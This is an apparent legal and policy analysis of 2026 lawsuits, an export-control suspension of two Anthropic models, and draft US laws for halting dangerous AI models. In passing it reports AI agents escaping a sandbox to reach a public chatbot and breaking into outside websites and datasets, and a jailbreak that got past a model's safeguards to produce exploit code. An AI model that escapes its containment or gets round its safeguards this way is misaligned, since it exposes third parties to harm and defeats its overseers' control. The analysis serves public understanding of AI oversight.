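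A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. Under *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, and the judge may count harm to the public. If officials show that they will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, the court presumes under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant, unless the defendant proves that the order would do it grave harm. Bonta could use this presumption if he sought a preliminary injunction, but the nonprofits could not.

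The nonprofits can cite real incidents. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website in June, and agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face in the July attack. But the injunction would leave the companies' current models in service, so it would do little to prevent a repeat. Its main purpose is to prevent much worse incidents involving later models.

Suppose a six-month freeze would cost the companies and their users $10 billion. It would be worth that if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is as hard to measure as the one from a month's delay in the negligence example, and the freeze would achieve it only if someone used the six months to improve safeguards. Under the sliding scale, a judge who takes the trillion-dollar loss seriously may accept a weaker legal case from the plaintiffs, though their claim must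 still be plausible.

Private plaintiffs also face a financial obstacle. If they win a preliminary injunction in California, they must give security for the defendant's losses, up to an amount the judge sets, in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. Public bodies are exempt. If each of the five companies lost $100 million a month, a six-month injunction would cost them $3 billion in total. A judge could require much lower security, but the companies would then bear most of their losses if the injunction was wrong.

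An injunction is even harder to get for smaller harms. Even if the clinic in the earlier example had seen the safety team's memo before the release, it would have been one of thousands of possible targets, and a court would probably have told it to sue for damages if it was harmed.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

Much of the plaintiffs' case relies on statements by the companies' own leaders. In Florida's motion, Uthmeier quotes Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, who saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control and did not think the company was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He also quotes Altman, who told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier's lawyers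 described the requested injunction as a rare one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed".

Courts normally exclude statements made outside court as hearsay, but they make an exception for a party's own statements, which can often include a senior official's remarks about the company's work. Altman's words are therefore usable against OpenAI. The nonprofits' evidence is harder to use, because a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not an admission by Meta. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had already left both OpenAI and Anthropic when he accused them of gambling with people's lives, so his accusation is not an admission by either company. Press reports are weaker still. Musk lost his bid partly because some of his evidence was hearsay or media coverage, and Uthmeier relies on a news report that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

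The warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, but much weaker evidence of what the next model will do. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is about the future of AI in general, not a particular system or date. Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world dates from 2015. Christiano's statement deserves far more weight because it concerns OpenAI, the very near term and the adequacy of the company's precautions.

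The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This may be the most useful admission for the nonprofits' case. If nobody could pay for the harm, it would be "irreparable," meaning that damages could not substitute for an injunction.

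Altman did not consent to Florida's order by asking governments to act, because a person can support rules that bind every developer and still oppose a rule that binds only one. Treating such remarks as confessions would also lead company lawyers to tell executives to stop making them, just as they may tell safety teams to stop writing memos.

### OpenAI's pause and its call for common rules

On 25 September, three days before Florida's motion, OpenAI reported that all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models "remain paused". An agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The pause was the company's second in less than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said training would resume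 "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place".

OpenAI's pause in training makes an emergency order look less urgent. However, courts are generally wary of a defendant who stops voluntarily and remains free to start again, and OpenAI had announced that it would. The pause also weakens any claim of hardship by OpenAI, because an order against training does little harm to a company that is not training. The parties disagree about who should decide that training is safe to resume. OpenAI would rely on its own confidence, while Uthmeier wants someone independent to approve the restart. Under a bad-faith test, OpenAI's honest confidence would be enough.

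Pusateri added that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry" rather than one company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he made the same point about California's suit, saying it singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab had identified. The argument is persuasive as policy, because if only OpenAI has to stop, customers can move to a rival whose models may be no safer, and the public loses a product for little added protection. But it is a weak legal defence, since a factory cannot justify polluting a river by pointing to other factories that do the same. The nonprofits partly avoid the objection by suing five companies, though developers abroad would still be free to continue.

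### Work done in other states

The provision that Uthmeier invokes makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it would have force beyond Florida's borders. A court with authority over a company can sometimes order it to change its conduct elsewhere, but OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so a Florida court's authority over it depends mainly on its dealings in Florida. Those include offering ChatGPT to Floridians, but not obviously training an experimental model on computers in another state. The US Constitution also limits a state's power to control business that takes place entirely outside it. The eight states would face the same difficulties with their request on self-improving models. Florida's requests about minors avoid most of these problems because they concern users in the state.

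California is a much better place to sue because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters there, which gives its courts general jurisdiction over them. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, could more easily object. Even in California, the place where the work is done may matter. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, although the company had set its pay policy in California. A developer could argue by analogy that the law does not cover a training run in a Texas data centre. The plaintiffs would answer that staff in San Francisco direct the run and that its agents can attack computers anywhere, including in California. No court has decided between these arguments.

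### Whether a judge could supervise the order

An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what would violate it, because a violation can be contempt of court. An injunction against "more capable" models would be hard to define. A new model might write better code than its predecessor but do worse on biology questions, or it might match its predecessor's performance at a tenth of the cost. A change that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably may also improve its performance on other tasks. The judge would need a set of capability tests and someone to run them.

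Florida's wording leaves approval to a third party but does not identify that party or the standard it would apply. A judge who specified both would create a licensing system for one company. The condition in the eight-state suits, "aligned with human values", has no agreed measure.

A court could supervise narrower orders in Bonta's case fairly easily. It might require OpenAI to keep test systems off the internet, watch its agents in real time and report any escape within a day. An outside expert could check compliance with each requirement without deciding whether a model was too dangerous to build.

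Courts have used such experts on software before. A 2002 judgment in the US government's competition case against Microsoft set up a three-member technical committee with access to the company's source code, and the judgment stayed in force until 2011. Microsoft had agreed to this arrangement in a settlement. The freeze the nonprofits want would require something similar at five companies, before trial and without the companies' consent.

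## How the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026

None of these plaintiffs has yet persuaded a court to halt a developer's work, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models out of service with a letter. Congress has never set a standard for suspending an AI model. The department relied on export-control law, which is mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from hostile states.

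### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The section on the scheme states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

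A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

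Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) both report that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

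On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power to test them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

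### The government's security reasons

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

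Officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the same abilities. An official who learns of one way around the safeguards has to assume there may be others, and cannot spend months writing a rule while attackers look for them.

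Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. It said that when it repeated the work with other models, less capable ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If this is right, the researchers found a gap in the filter but did not reach the abilities it was meant to block. But Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, and officials have not released the assessment behind the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

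The directive was poorly suited to the danger, even as the government described it. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, but a licence rule based on nationality would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who was trying to repair the safeguards. The department focused on nationality because it was applying export-control law, although the dispute was about whether the safeguards worked.

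### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country and can also require a licence. The department usually makes such rules in public, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern specific customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

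Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that requires a finding of "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities give this finding some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using such a finding to justify a worldwide rule. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the department had in mind.

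It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

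The department has two possible answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, could themselves be controlled technology. The department could also argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its outputs. The first argument would justify controls on particular outputs, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. The department's existing rules are an obstacle to the second argument. Under those rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

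### Why a court could do little about it

These objections would have a good chance of succeeding in an ordinary case against an agency. But section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public consultation and judicial review. A challenger therefore cannot use the Act's arbitrary-and-capricious test.

The remaining claim is that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, explained how hard such a claim is to win. The department had barred a Chinese textile company from receiving US exports because of alleged forced labour. To overturn that decision, the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" statutory prohibition.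 An ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough, and judges defer even further on national security. The court quoted an earlier description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, and refused to suspend the ban.

Two of the court's answers to the textile company would also weaken a challenge to the Anthropic directive. Judge Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* by breaking its own regulations, and most of the arguments about remote access and military intelligence rest on regulations and advisory opinions. The company had also argued that a pending bill proved the department lacked the power it was using. The court replied that such a bill could still be useful by settling the dispute.

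A more promising argument is that the department skipped a procedure required by the act itself. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. If the House members are right about the act, the department breached a statutory duty, which courts take more seriously than a breach of its own regulations. Constitutional claims are also possible.

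The department would thus have faced a more lenient standard in court than a developer would under limited review. Any breach of statute is a ground for intervening under limited review, whereas the department could have won even if it had misread its statute.

Anthropic did not sue. The only reported challenge came from a customer, Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm from losing Fable, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the directive. No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful. The next developer to receive such a directive may not sue either, because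 it will be losing customers every day and will need the department's goodwill to get the restriction lifted.

### How the voluntary review works

The executive order's scheme applies to "covered frontier models", a category that depends on a model's ability to carry out or assist advanced cyber operations. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not count. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using classified tests. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

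Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later, but did not publish it. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) found that the framework covers only closed models. For now it leaves out models with downloadable weights, which developers cannot recall after release. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

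A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major companies stay out. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Cooperating does not guarantee that a developer will avoid restrictions. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, and the government restricted the model three days after it.

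Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It limited the release at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a general release in July.

### Licensing without published criteria

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. Officials set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model, all without explicit authority from Congress. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries more about what a secret process would allow, such as giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. The free-market R Street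 Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" it can use whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Some critics also suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* reports that a California judge later found the designation to be unlawful retaliation.

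The term "licensing" fits the June directive exactly, because the directive required a licence. The review is formally only a request, but few companies will refuse officials who have just shown that they can shut down a rival's product in an evening. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than an open licensing law, which would normally specify what an applicant had to prove.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the government's discretion over the process. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping its test methods secret. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a maximum review period, after which the developer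 could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. The Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power with strict time limits, a proportionality test and judicial review. The FRONTIER Act would write some of these ideas into law.

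The June restriction lasted 18 days, so a remedy would have had to work quickly to help. Congress would have been very unlikely to override the restriction in that time, since both chambers would have had to act and the president could have vetoed the result. Access to the courts would help only if Congress also replaced the *ultra vires* test and judges ruled within days. Written reasons could have helped on the first evening, because Anthropic could have answered them with its results from weaker models or learned of evidence it had not seen.

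Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releases of frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". The administration has since turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed an accord on safety controls and outside audits, which the president called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The accord does not limit the department's power to send another letter.

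## Proposed laws for suspending a dangerous model

Two proposals from the second half of 2026 would replace such letters with a defined power to suspend a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model before the developer can challenge the decision in court. The AEGIS Act, a draft by Anthropic that became public in October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. Neither requires proof that the developer was dishonest, careless or in breach of a duty, so both go well beyond limited review.

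### What the Secretary could order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could restrict a model without shutting it down. For example, if an agent could break into power companies' networks, the Secretary might remove its hacking tools but still allow it to process invoices, or allow only customers the developer has vetted to use it.

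Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer cannot avoid the order by retraining and renaming the model. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of large-scale harm. On a literal reading, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm can be years away. A model now on sale that might help someone build a biological weapon in 2029 would qualify. A court would probably give "imminent" more meaning, since otherwise Congress could have left it out.

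### The timetable

The Secretary starts by issuing a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too urgent to wait. If the developer uses every day the bill allows, the dispute follows this timeline.

| Day | Event |
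|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 130 to 135 | A final order issued between day 40 and day 45 lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

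A developer can shorten the wait by applying quickly, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision. A developer that applies on day 1 must receive a decision by day 31, and the suspension ends by day 38 if no final order follows. The Secretary has good reason to meet these deadlines, because a final order can be issued only while the provisional order is in force, and only after a decision on any application for a hearing.

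At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define the phrase. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, despite being the developer's opponent at the hearing.

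Until a final order exists, no court can review or pause the provisional one, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, ordinary court review never becomes available. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales, or $900 million for a model that earns $20 million a day, on weak evidence that no judge has examined. The restriction of June 2026 lasted 18 days and would have fitted within this period.

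The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. But this rule is hard to enforce, because the second order would also be provisional and courts cannot review provisional orders. The constitutional exception is also narrow, preserving only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover a company that accepts that the law is constitutional but says the Secretary used it to punish a critic. A court might still hear that company's claim, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it intends to bar review of constitutional claims.

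A short delay before judicial review is defensible, because courts normally review finished decisions and officials who had to defend a lawsuit in the first week would have less time to find out whether the model was dangerous. These reasons do not justify barring review after the order has lapsed, when nothing urgent remains. Congress could fix this by letting developers challenge an expired provisional order.

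### How a court would review a final order

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test, for which the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The US road safety agency had scrapped a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers would detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, but it did not decide that cars should have airbags.

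Under *State Farm*, an agency's decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. It also fails if the result is too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment.

Suppose the Secretary suspends an agent that can shut down power stations. At the hearing, the company produces tests in which its filter blocked 99% of attacks on power stations. If the final order ignores these tests, the company will probably win in court. But if the Secretary explains that the tests used only last year's attacks, the order will probably stand, even if the judge finds the company's expert more convincing. Predicting what a new model will do is a question at the frontiers of science, and in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told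 judges to defer most to an agency's predictions on such questions.

The test still has some force. Judges assess the reasons an agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't invent better ones in court. Judges can also reject a false reason, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when it sent back a Commerce Secretary's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official explanation was contrived. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide for themselves what a statute means, so the Secretary's reading of "imminent" would not bind them.

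The developer's bigger problem is getting relief quickly. US courts can usually pause an agency's order during a lawsuit if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The FRONTIER Act allows a pause only if the judge "determines" that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. The judge may therefore have to decide the whole case before giving any relief, and much of the 90 days could pass before then. The Secretary can then renew the order on a new finding, and the developer would have to challenge that too.

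### Closing off other federal powers

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could immediately sue to have it declared so. The *Section-by-Section Summary* published by the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's co-author, says this rule would bind any "federal actor". Section 8 would give the government strong power over developers, but with requirements for written reasons, deadlines and an expiry date.

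The protection depends on the official's reason for acting. The clause applies if a restriction rests wholly or "in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk. It would cover an export-control letter that an official sent because a model could bring down the power grid. An official who cited foreign espionage, or a danger below the bill's thresholds, could still use export law. The government would thus face the fewest limits when restricting less dangerous models, and developers would have to prove that officials had disguised their real reason.

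The clause binds only federal officials, so state attorneys general could still ask state courts for injunctions under general consumer and nuisance law, as Florida's and California's did in 2026.

### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the amended SB 1047 preserved some "pre-harm enforcement". The company's position has since changed. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) accepts that there should ultimately be a way to block models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and sets out several ways to do so.

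According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, the AEGIS draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the scale of harm that the FRONTIER Act covers. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Business Today reports that the department could not shut the model down itself, even if it agreed with the evaluators. It would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and no other federal agency could act.

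The published accounts do not give a standard of proof. Under the usual civil test, the department would have to prove that a serious risk probably exists, but not that a disaster will probably happen.

| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can first stop the model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who has to justify the suspension | The Secretary at the hearing, then the developer has to show in court that the order is unlawful | The Commerce Department, from the start |
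| What the court decides | Whether the Secretary's reasons hold up | Whether to suspend the model |
| The model during the dispute | Suspended or restricted | Still available |
| Weight of the developer's own judgment | Evidence that the Secretary has to answer | Evidence that a judge weighs before any suspension |

Neither design requires anyone to defer to the developer. But under AEGIS, the developer's decision to release stands until the government wins its case, which matters a great deal when the evidence is inconclusive. Another option in Anthropic's framework would give the company's judgment more weight. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding of significant risk in the developer's own report or an independent evaluation, and not on its own view of the risk. An honest developer might then supply the evidence for its own suspension,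 while one that played down the danger could avoid suspension unless the evaluator disagreed.

People who distrust judges on technical questions have a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act, because courts would review an agency's reasoning without deciding whether a model is too dangerous. AEGIS would have a judge decide that question, which appeals to people who fear that officials will misuse the power to suspend models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument because its own models went offline after a letter in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the AEGIS draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

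### What a mistake costs under each design

Suppose officials receive a warning about a model that earns $20 million a day. If the warning is true, the model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $50 billion disaster. A judge can find out for certain whether the warning is true, but needs five days.

Under AEGIS, a false warning costs nothing, but a true one leaves the public exposed for five days, at an expected cost of about $2.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a true warning stops the model immediately, but a false one could keep it off the market for 45 days and cost $900 million. If p is the probability that the warning is true, letting the Secretary act first is better when p × $2,500 million is greater than (1 − p) × $900 million, which means when p is above about 26%.

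The result depends on the daily risk. If a truly dangerous model had only a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster each day, five days' exposure would have an expected cost of $250 million, and the warning would have to be at least 78% likely to be true. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes most sense for imminent dangers, which is a good reason to read "imminent" strictly.

Combining the two would work better than either alone. If the Secretary could suspend the model at once but had to get a judge's approval within five days, a false warning would cost only $100 million. Acting first would then be worthwhile whenever the warning was more than about 4% likely to be true. Most of the cost of a mistake under the FRONTIER Act comes from the 45 days without court review, rather than from letting an official act first. Anthropic's options include a similar arrangement, in which emergency measures end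 after a set period unless a court upholds them, but AEGIS does not include it.

Real judges would sometimes be wrong, and five days may be too short to examine a new model. But federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can initially last up to 14 days. If AEGIS keeps that procedure, requiring a judge to decide before a model is suspended need not be slow.

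### Benefits against catastrophic risk

Even without an emergency, licensed evaluators would hold the largest developers' models to the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, which requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very valuable model could therefore pass despite a very large risk. For example, a model that brought benefits of $200 billion a year could pass with nearly a 2% annual chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The definition does not specify whether it matters if thePeople who benefit are different from those who would suffer the catastrophe. The benchmark also weighs only catastrophic risk against the benefits, so thousands of separate thefts like the one from the clinic might not count against the model at all.

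To suspend a model by emergency order, the Secretary must find that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary does not apply this benchmark and has no duty to consider the model's benefits, so the Secretary could suspend a model that the evaluators had passed. A model that failed the benchmark could stay on sale if the danger was not imminent. Evaluators who think the danger is imminent must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

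### Who makes the first release decision

The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to approve a model before its developer releases it. A large developer's framework must cover how the company reviews its own test results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it internally, and the government can intervene only if the danger is imminent. Critics want the government involved earlier. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories also want more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally.

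The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would need independent audits. The Act does not provide for a government examination before release. That is defensible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can be ordered to switch it off later, and requiring approval would delay every safe model to catch a few dangerous ones. It is much harder to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

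Problems after release may also become harder to detect, which would make it riskier to rely on officials to notice a danger in time. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

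### More than 50 casualties or $1 billion

Critics can fairly say that thresholds this high exclude almost everything that has gone wrong so far. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents leading AI companies had disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The clinic's theft would fall far below these thresholds. The FRONTIER Act also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a thousand criminals acting separately each used an agent to steal $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but the Secretary might have no power to act.

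However, the thresholds measure possible harm, so officials would not have to wait for a disaster. A small break-in could be good evidence that the same model might cause a much larger one. The record Baker Botts describes therefore does not prove that officials would not have used the power.

Defenders also make a good argument that suspension should be reserved for severe harms. Suspending a popular model disrupts the work of millions of users, including hospitals and security teams, and ordinary lawsuits can deal with smaller harms. Numerical thresholds make it harder for an official to shut down a company over an embarrassing chatbot. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, so developers already assess risks of that size.

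A less-discussed weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that its numerical thresholds set a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum probability. A model with an even chance of killing 40 people falls outside the Act, while one with a small chance of killing 60 may fall within it. Only the word "material" excludes remote dangers. A test based on expected harm would be more logical, but it would depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well, and developers would dispute the estimates.

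The definition also affects Anthropic's defence in June that weaker models could do what its own had done. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. It might have a better argument under another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available". Anyone can use a rival's public model, so the developer could argue that the same help is already publicly available.

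### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets lower thresholds. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from their most expensive AI systems to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend an account. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

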